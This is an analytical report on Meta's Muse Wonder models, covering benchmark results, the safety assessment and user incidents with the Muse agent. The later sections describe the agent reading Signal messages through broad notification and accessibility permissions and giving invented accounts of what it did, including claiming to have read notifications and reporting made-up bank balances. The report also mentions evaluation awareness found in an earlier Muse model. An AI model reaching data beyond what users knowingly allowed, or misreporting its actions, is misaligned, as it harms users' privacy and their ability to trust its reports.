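In this example, both models gain six points on unfamiliar tasks for every ten they gain on targeted ones, so their points form two parallel lines. Muse Wonder Full's line is six points higher, so when both models score 70 on targeted tasks, it gets 58 on unfamiliar ones and Muse Spark 1.3 gets 52. This upward shift is the main result of the experiment. If Meta had only trained Muse Wonder Full harder on the targeted tasks, its points would have moved to the right without rising above the old line.

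Meta attributes the shift to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. This is plausible, since a model that learned more in pretraining has more knowledge to use on unfamiliar tasks. But Meta also expanded reinforcement learning for the Wonder models and trained them on diverse, long-running tasks, and more varied post-training could produce the same shift. To separate the two causes, Meta would have to give the same post-training to a small and a large base model and compare the results.

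It also matters how much the unfamiliar tasks differed from the model's training. 雷峰网 observes that a model trained to repair code is still doing much the same job when it repairs a program it has never seen. Unfamiliar programming tools make the job harder, and visual design requires different skills altogether. The article proposes testing models on a series of tasks increasingly far from their training, which would show where performance begins to drop, as a single average can't.

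In the model card, Meta lists visual and spatial reasoning, particularly in 3D, among the model's known weaknesses. Wang acknowledged after the launch that his team had not explicitly trained the model to make 3D demonstration games.

The experiment did not include competitors' models, so it can't show whether Meta's models depend on targeted training more or less than others do. It also did not include Muse Wonder, the version intended for the Muse agent. Muse Wonder, too, has a larger base model than Muse Spark 1.3, so it would probably show some of the same improvement, but Meta did not publish a measurement of this.

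### The safety assessment

In the model card, Meta assessed three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, and humans losing control of AI systems. These are the areas covered by Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy for managing the most severe risks from its models.

In the most serious finding, Meta could "not rule out" that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, reaches the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's original framework, from February 2025, set that threshold at "significant uplift". Under that framework, a model was high risk if it would give someone substantial help toward a catastrophic attack, even if the help would not be enough to make the attack possible. It was critical if it would enable an attack that could not otherwise happen, and moderate if it would give no significant help. Meta has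 since revised the framework but still uses the labels "high" and "moderate".

"Not rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is dangerous. Meta can test whether a model answers difficult questions about laboratory work, but it can't safely test whether the answers would help someone build a weapon. If the model does well, the company has to allow for the possibility that its answers would help.

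Meta then added safeguards, including separate programs, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests and answers. With these in place, it rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower" in all three areas. Users can't remove the classifiers while Muse Wonder runs only on Meta's servers, but they could if Meta released the weights. This gives Meta a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep its best model closed.

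Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* had already reached the same conclusion about chemical and biological risk for the original Muse Spark and another version of it. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* added that Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity either before it added safeguards. Pogorelec's description of the Wonder card mentions the finding only for chemical and biological misuse. It would be surprising if a stronger model were less useful to hackers, so if Meta did rule out high cyber risk for Muse Wonder, it should explain how.

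In the model card, Meta also acknowledges that the models can give false or biased answers and make mistakes in multi-step reasoning. They may perform worse in languages they don't support strongly, and Meta did not test every language in the training data. Meta recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action, so a developer following this advice can't rely entirely on Active Focus to decide when to ask for confirmation.

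### The promised full report

Meta called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date" at the launch and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", Pogorelec reported. No such report seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than seven weeks later.

The delay departs from Meta's earlier practice. In April, Meta introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports as part of a more rigorous approach to releasing models. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated July 9, the day Meta released the model, and is more than a hundred pages long. Meta released the much stronger Muse Wonder with a 13-page card.

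Meta's longer report on Muse Spark 1.1 included the kind of detail that would help settle several of the questions above. It gave sample sizes and confidence intervals, which readers need to judge a lead like the one on MemoryBench. Meta also examined whether the model's actions matched its beliefs and whether it admitted earlier misbehaviour, and interviewed the model about its training and deployment.

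A full report could also show whether Muse Wonder shares the evaluation awareness that Apollo Research found in Muse Spark. Such awareness would make it harder to assess Meta's claim that Muse Wonder is its most aligned model.

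## Outside tests of Muse Wonder

Artificial Analysis tested both Wonder models for its Intelligence Index, partly on tasks that Meta could not have seen in advance. At launch, Muse Wonder scored six points below the best model. On the next major version of the index, published on October 27, it was 14 points behind.

### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of a model's results on separate tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in version 5:

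| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Carry out long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions from long PDFs | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 10% | No |
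| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks by typing commands | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 63% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. That contributes 0.15 × 63, or about 9.5, of its 57 points.

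The tests treat partial success differently. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent gets credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on the whole task if it breaks any of the task's rules. For example, an agent that has to issue a refund, update a spreadsheet and email the customer still gets two thirds of the credit if it doesn't send the email, but gets none if it refunds more than the rules allow.

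GDP.pdf is stricter. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria per task. A model that meets each one 92% of the time would pass about a third of the tasks, if its mistakes were independent:

0.92¹³ ≈ 34%

Muse Wonder Full's score of 33%, the highest on this test when version 5 came out, is therefore better than it looks. The test also resembles part of the insurance claim described earlier, where missing one exclusion in the policy could make the claim fail.

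In a private test, the tester keeps the tasks or the answers unpublished so that developers can't train their models on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private share of the index to 40% on September 4 and said the change was meant to prevent gaming. The share was 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. The protection isn't perfect, because Muse Wonder runs only on Meta's servers, so the tester has to send the tasks there.

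### The launch-day scores

When the Wonder models came out, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, tying Claude Sonnet 5.5 and trailing only Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Muse Wonder scored 52, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

These scores almost certainly come from version 4.3. Chen mentions ten tests, the number in that version, and Artificial Analysis gave the same 53 points to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 when it announced version 4.3. The match also makes Chen's other figures more credible.

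Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on version 4.3 of the index, four points below Muse Wonder and eight below Muse Wonder Full. Meta had gained more by updating Muse Spark. Version 1.1 scored eight points more than the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), and version 1.3 added nine more. Those 17 points were measured on older versions of the index, and points may be harder to gain at higher scores. But on this evidence, most of Meta's progress between April and October came before the larger model.

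### Muse Wonder's 44 points on version 5

Totals from different versions of the index are not comparable. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on September 2, 48 on version 4.3 and 37 on what appears to be version 5, although the model had not become worse. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 63 to 51 between the first two of these versions. On version 4.3, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 48, Muse Wonder Full 56 and Muse Wonder 52. Mixing versions, which gives 62, 56 and 44 for the same three models, could make Meta's models appear to be declining.

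In a small revision on August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and changed the models that grade answers in three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Muse Wonder's one-point deficit to GPT-6 Astra at launch therefore means little.

Readers can compare the gap between two models within each version. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the rival models' totals with version 5 on October 27, and its November article on Muse Ember gives Muse Wonder's total of 44.

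| Rival | Rival's score, version 4.3 | Lead over Muse Wonder (52) | Rival's score, version 5 | Lead over Muse Wonder (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 6 | 58 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 1 | 57 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 1 | 50 | 6 |

Muse Wonder fell further behind all three. Different reasoning settings are unlikely to explain this. Its 44 and the version 5 scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were all measured at "max" effort, as was GPT-6 Astra's 53 on version 4.3. Chen does not give Muse Wonder's setting at launch. If it was lower, the model could probably have scored more than 52 at max effort, and its gap to GPT-6 Astra has widened even more than the table shows.

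The announcement of version 5 gives no total for Muse Wonder Full, only its first place on GDP.pdf. That test was already in version 4.3, so the result doesn't prove that Artificial Analysis ran the model on all nine tests. If it did, the model's total was at most 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon was next. Muse Wonder Full would then be at least eight points behind Opus 5.5, compared with two at the launch.

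### Why the gap widened

Part of the answer is that scores are more spread out on version 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and max effort were 20 points apart on version 4.3 and 29 points apart on version 5. The same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 to 20 points. Each comparison is within a single model, with the same training, so the extra spread must come from the tests.

If differences between models stretch by the same factor of about 1.5 to 2, Muse Wonder's six-point gap to Opus 5.5 would grow to between 9 and 12 points, which is most of the observed 14-point gap. But the one-point gap to GPT-6 Astra would grow to at most two points, and it grew to 13.

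A less flattering explanation is overfitting to the public tests, the "benchmaxxing" described earlier, which would make Muse Wonder's score drop when private tests gained weight. But the private share rose by only 15 percentage points between the two versions, and all of that came from FrontierCode 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 42% on it. Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, scored 27.2%, and Muse Wonder presumably did at least as well. In that case, FrontierCode accounts for no more than about two points of the gap:

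0.15 × (42 − 27.2) ≈ 2.2

Overfitting could also have raised Muse Wonder's scores on the three public tests that Artificial Analysis removed, which made up 25% of version 4.3. But to explain the remaining ten points or so by which the gap widened, Muse Wonder would have had to lead GPT-6 Astra by an average of about 40 points on those tests, which is hard to believe when the two models' totals were nearly equal.

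The change in the skills measured probably matters more. Terminal-Bench-Science is new and counts for 15%, and Artificial Analysis replaced the physics and academic tests with harder selections. The results of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with a total of 46, show how much these tests can cost a model:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63% | 34% | 4.4 points |
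| CritPt v2, hard subset | 72% | 45% | 2.7 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 64% | 37% | 2.7 points |

These three tests account for nearly ten points of the 11-point gap between the two models. Muse Wonder's strengths may differ from Kimi's, but its total is similar, and weak science results would produce the same kind of gap. GPT-6 Astra is unusually good at science, which helps explain why Muse Wonder fell further behind it than behind Opus 5.5.

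This doesn't fully rule out overfitting, because a model that had only practised on the old public tests would also do badly on a new one. Muse Wonder's results on each of the nine tests would help to separate the explanations. It probably lacks the skill if it trails mainly on science, in both public and private tests, while overfitting is more likely if it trails on private tests whatever the subject. The best check would be to write new questions of the same type and difficulty as the old public ones, because a model that had learned the skill should do about as well on both sets.

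The results on AutomationBench-AA are some evidence in Meta's favour. Artificial Analysis found Muse Wonder level with GPT-6 Astra on this private test of 657 tasks, at about 68%. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 58%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. With so many tasks, the standard error of that ten-point difference is less than three points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The test is also among the closest of the nine to a personal agent's work, since the agent has to move between apps while obeying rules.

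### What Muse Wonder costs per task

Artificial Analysis also measures how much it pays, on average, for a model to complete one task in the index. All the figures below are for version 5 at max effort:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |

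Muse Wonder is poor value by this measure. It costs more than GPT-6 Astra and scores 13 points lower. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher than Muse Wonder at less than a fifth of the cost.

The fiftyfold difference in cost between Meta's two models comes almost entirely from their prices. Muse Wonder costs 40 times as much as Muse Ember per token of new input or output and 50 times as much per token of cached input, which makes up most of the bill in agent tasks. The two models must therefore use similar numbers of tokens.

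Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $1.60 per task at max effort on version 4.3, but GPT-6 Astra's cost nearly doubled between that version and version 5. If Muse Spark 1.3's cost rose by as much, it would be around $3 on version 5, a little under half of Muse Wonder's. The earlier calculation for a 100-step insurance claim gave about the same ratio.

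Muse Ember scored the same as Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA, which is again the most awkward result for the Muse agent. This strengthens the case for running the free version without Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder could still be worth its price on harder tasks, which account for the eight-point difference in the total.

### The July claim about GPT-5.5

The index allows an indirect check of Wang's July claim that Watermelon had caught up with GPT-5.5, though only for the finished model. Watermelon and GPT-5.5 can be compared through OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

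By its release, Watermelon had almost certainly passed GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. On August 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 55 points and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and Muse Wonder 52, and Muse Wonder Full scored higher still. Comparing across versions could mislead, since changes between them can favour one model over another, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.5 would have to gain more than nine points on GPT-5.6 Sol to overtake Muse Wonder, which is unlikely.

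The claim about July is also plausible, partly because it was modest. Muse Spark 1.2 scored about 54 when it came out on August 5, a point below GPT-5.5. If an update of Avocado could get that close five weeks after the town hall, a much larger model could well have reached GPT-5.5's level already.

By then GPT-5.5 was no longer the top model. Claude Fable 5 led the index on July 10 with 60 points, five more than GPT-5.5 had on the same version of the index. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50, up from two in early June.

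Measured on version 4.3, the best score then rose in three months from 50, for Claude Fable 5, to 58, for October's leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder, with 52, would have led the index in early July. In October it was six points behind the leader, about as far behind as GPT-5.5 had been in July. Muse Wonder Full was two points behind.

### Other tests and the position in December

People's preferences are a different kind of evidence, and for Meta the available result concerns an earlier model. On Text Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 ranked sixth there in July with a rating of 1,490, against 1,505 for Claude Fable 5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 15-point difference means that people would prefer Claude's answer only about 52% of the time:

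1 / (1 + 10^(−15/400)) ≈ 0.52

Muse Spark 1.1 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at about the same time. A model can evidently be much weaker than another at long tasks even when its chat answers seem nearly as good. Muse Wonder's users might likewise notice less of a gap than they would expect from its index score, at least until they give it a long task.

Chen wrote on October 13 that nobody had published independent tests of Active Memory or Active Focus, the two abilities Meta promoted most. The official SWE-Marathon leaderboard is relevant to persistence, but it covers only coding, and the score there is for Muse Wonder Full.

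With version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a second measure, the Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Comparing GPT-5.5 and Muse Wonder on that scale would test Wang's claim better than comparing them indirectly through GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer models have since raised the top score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which uses version 5.0.1, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Carbon second. Seven models were already ahead of Muse Wonder's 44 points when version 5 came out, so these two bring the number to at least nine. Unless the small revision to 5.0.1 changed the scores much, Muse Wonder was at least 14 points behind the leader by early December, too far to count as a frontier model on this index.

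## What users of the Muse agent reported

The Muse agent gained users quickly, and complaints about it reached the press within weeks. The agent launched on Muse Spark, as *Meta wants you to trust Muse* (Kantra, 2026) also reported. Watermelon came out only in October, so users' experiences in September are not evidence about Watermelon.

### Downloads and active users

People downloaded the Muse app 5 million times in its first 22 days, according to data from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower cited in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026). Only 23 apps had ever reached that number so fast. Muse was also ahead of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the same stage, but the comparison with ChatGPT favors Muse because OpenAI released its app months after the website, when many people were already using the chatbot in a browser.

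The download count includes people who opened the app once or never, and excludes people who use the agent only on the website or in WhatsApp. Advertising also affects the count, and Meta promoted the app heavily to the more than 3.6 billion users of its other services, according to a Reuters investigation by Paul (2026), *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, called the app's first place in the American iPhone download chart a sign of "significant curiosity if nothing else".

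Meta's internal data come closer to measuring use. By the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving the agent at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million were using it in some way, and the additional users may have been reading reminders or the results of scheduled jobs.

Hutchinson took the weekly figure as a sign that the app was keeping people's interest, but it was too early to tell. At an even pace, the Sensor Tower count works out at:

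5 million × 7 / 22 ≈ 1.6 million downloads a week

About half of the 3 million people could therefore have been trying the agent for the first time that week.

A later figure is more informative because it includes the people who gave up. Paul cites a disclosure by Meta that about a quarter of the people who had set up accounts came back each day. With the 10 million accounts that Mark Zuckerberg announced on October 21, that would be about 2.5 million people a day. New users can't account for much of that total, since the agent had been gaining around 230,000 accounts a day until then.

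People who return to the agent haven't necessarily got anything done with it. Someone who opens the app to cancel a restaurant booking made for the wrong day counts as a returning user. Meta also designed the agent to contact people between sessions, so some may open the app only because it sent them a message.

These figures don't separate paying subscribers from free users, which matters because Meta planned to give subscribers Muse Wonder first. The September figures also predate the model, and a single retention rate can't show whether Muse Wonder raised retention.

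### Bookings, phone calls and blocked websites

Booking travel is hard for an agent because it takes many steps and mistakes cost money. At launch the Muse agent could book some flights through Duffel, a British company whose software connects to live travel systems, according to the travel news site PhocusWire. The user asks for a trip, and Duffel presents options, makes the booking and handles any changes. Hotel bookings were to follow. The agent could also use its browser to book on an airline's own website.

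PhocusWire asked the agent why a traveller would go through Duffel, and it answered that this "is usually the smoother route". That may well be true, since a direct connection doesn't fail when an airline redesigns its booking page. But the answer is weak evidence, because it came from a model in a product that has Duffel built in. A traveller might also care more about the fare than about a smooth booking. A better test would be to book the same flight through Duffel and through the airline's booking page, then compare the price, the time taken and the number of errors.

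In mid-September Alexandr Wang announced that Meta was expanding a trial in which the agent makes phone calls. Pearl, citing an earlier Reuters article, reports that Meta also tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge", a person who makes the call. This makes some early success stories hard to interpret. If a user gets a table at a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone, a person may have made the call, in which case the booking is not evidence of what the model can do.

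Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, so replacing Muse Spark with Muse Wonder would not fix them. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon doesn't let the agent shop on its site, and that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't allow agents to access customers' accounts and act for them.

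Paul notes that Meta warns new users the agent may make mistakes, and that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions.

### The complaint about Apple's Messages app

In late September Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, accused the agent of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, disputed this, saying the company did not believe the agent had read them without the user's consent.

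A software developer then tried to find out whether the accusation was technically possible. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes two experiments with Micro.blog, Reece's own Mac program. Like the Muse app, it runs outside the "sandbox", a set of restrictions that keeps a program away from other programs' files:

- The program tried to open the database in which Messages stores its chats. The Mac's operating system, macOS, blocked it, because the user had not granted a permission called Full Disk Access.
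- The program tried to get at the database through Terminal, another program that might already have that permission. macOS displayed a request for approval, which Aten would have noticed.

Reece was "pretty confident" that the agent does not read the Messages database without permission. The experiments support that narrow conclusion, but a program with the right permissions can also read messages from the screen.

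The agent made things worse by telling Aten that it had read his notifications, which Reece considers a hallucination, or something the model made up. When asked why it did something, a language model can give a plausible explanation without any record of what happened, so the agent's log of its actions would be better evidence than its explanation.

### Signal messages

In November, a Meta employee wrote in an internal post that the agent had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote, adding that she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had found the agent had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

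Paul writes that Reuters then tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked the agent to read Signal messages on several operating systems, and it succeeded on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. It relied on broader permissions that the user had granted during setup, not on one of Meta's connectors.

The agent did not have to break Signal's encryption. On Android, the process works roughly like this:

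1. The sister's phone encrypts the message, so Signal's servers can't read it.
2. The employee's phone decrypts it and displays the text in a notification.
3. Android lets any app with "notification access" read the notifications of other apps.
4. The agent reads the text there and can mention it in a chat.

On the laptop, the agent combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides so that people with disabilities can operate a computer. This method does not require the Messages database or Full Disk Access, so Reece's experiments did not rule it out. It could explain what happened to Aten if he had allowed the agent to take screenshots and use the accessibility tools, although the testers tried it with Signal, not Messages.

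The Reuters testers asked for the messages, whereas the employee received her reminder without asking. The test therefore shows that the agent can access Signal messages, but the only evidence that it does so without being asked is what employees wrote. Their claim is fairly credible because two of them independently noticed messages about apps they had not connected.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, answered that the agent can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. According to Ma, Meta also said that Android users have to opt in to notification access. Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice in the settings. This conflicts with the colleague's post about a default permission, possibly because employees use different versions of the agent from the public. The colleague may instead have tapped "allow" during setup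 without realising how much it covered.

Even if Meta is right about the permissions, they don't work as many people would expect. Meta has told users that they have full control over which apps they connect, so someone who connects a calendar but not Signal could reasonably conclude that Signal is off limits. But notification access is a single permission covering every app that displays notifications, and users wouldn't guess from its name that an AI agent will read messages from a sister, who never agreed to this, and bring them up later.

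The consequences could be serious for someone like a journalist, who might use Signal to protect a source and then expose the conversation by installing an agent to manage a calendar. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly once people give them access to a lot of personal data.

Apple changed its operating system in the week of November 18 to give people more control over how agents use their data. Paul links the change to Aten's complaint. The change may prevent similar disputes, but it doesn't show what permissions Aten had given or what the agent did on his Mac. The Signal tests leave little doubt about the access itself, but it is still disputed whether users knowingly agreed to it.

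### Messages that seemed meant for other people

Employees also reported getting messages unrelated to their own lives. One employee used the agent to get weather and tide information for fishing. In early November, it also told him that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with the agent and feared that it was sending him another person's information. Paul reports that other employees got unexpected messages about career advice, childcare and product orders that had nothing to do with them.

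The two main explanations are that the agent mixed up people's accounts, which would be a serious leak, or that it invented the messages. A member of Meta's superintelligence unit favoured the second and blamed the built-in prompts meant to engage people between sessions. If the model is prompted for a useful update and has nothing to report, it may make one up. He wrote that the invented messages tend to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and that some people had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

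The exact amounts in the fishing chat don't show whether it was leaked or invented, because a language model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. The topics are also weak evidence. A leak should produce plenty of dull messages, since most real conversations are about ordinary things, but employees are more likely to report a stranger's bank balance than a stranger's shopping list. Meta's use of a separate virtual machine for each person doesn't rule out a leak either, because the model runs elsewhere.

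Meta could check by searching its records for the two balances. If they appeared in another user's data shortly before the message, the agent had leaked them. If they appeared nowhere, the model had almost certainly invented them.

Roberts said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. He did not say that all of them were hallucinations. Ma goes further, writing that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but does not say who confirmed this. Reuters, whose reporting Ma's article retells, could not establish whether the agent was inventing the information or passing on other people's. Invention seems more likely because language models often make things up, but outsiders can't verify this.

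An invented balance can also do harm if the user believes it. The fisherman knew at once that something was wrong because he had not connected a bank, but a user who had connected one might write a cheque that bounces.

The frequency of such messages is unknown. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions. Because many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems to the agent's developers, they show what kinds of failure occur but are a poor guide to how often. Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents", but Meta has an interest in describing them that way, and Paul quotes no error rate from the company to support the description.

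### Whether any of this concerns Muse Wonder

Aten's complaint and the September trials of phone calls and flight bookings came before Muse Wonder's release. The message about bank balances came after it, but the employee's post, as quoted, does not identify the model that produced the message, which could have been Muse Spark, Muse Wonder or a version that only employees had. The same uncertainty applies to the Signal tests.

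A useful comparison would give the same tasks to the agent with each model. It would need a lot of them. Suppose the agent completes 70% of tasks with Muse Spark and 80% with Muse Wonder. If a reviewer tries n tasks with each, the standard error of the difference is:

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n)

With 10 tasks per model, this is 19 percentage points, so the ten-point improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 400, it is 3 points, and the improvement would be clear. A reviewer who spends a week with the agent can find a new kind of mistake but can't measure a difference of this size.

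Changing the model probably wouldn't fix the Signal problem, because the problem depends on the permissions the agent already has. A stronger model could even make it worse. With Active Focus, Muse Wonder should try another approach when one fails, which helps when an insurer's upload page breaks. But the same behavior could lead an agent to read Signal notifications when it can't find a Signal connector.
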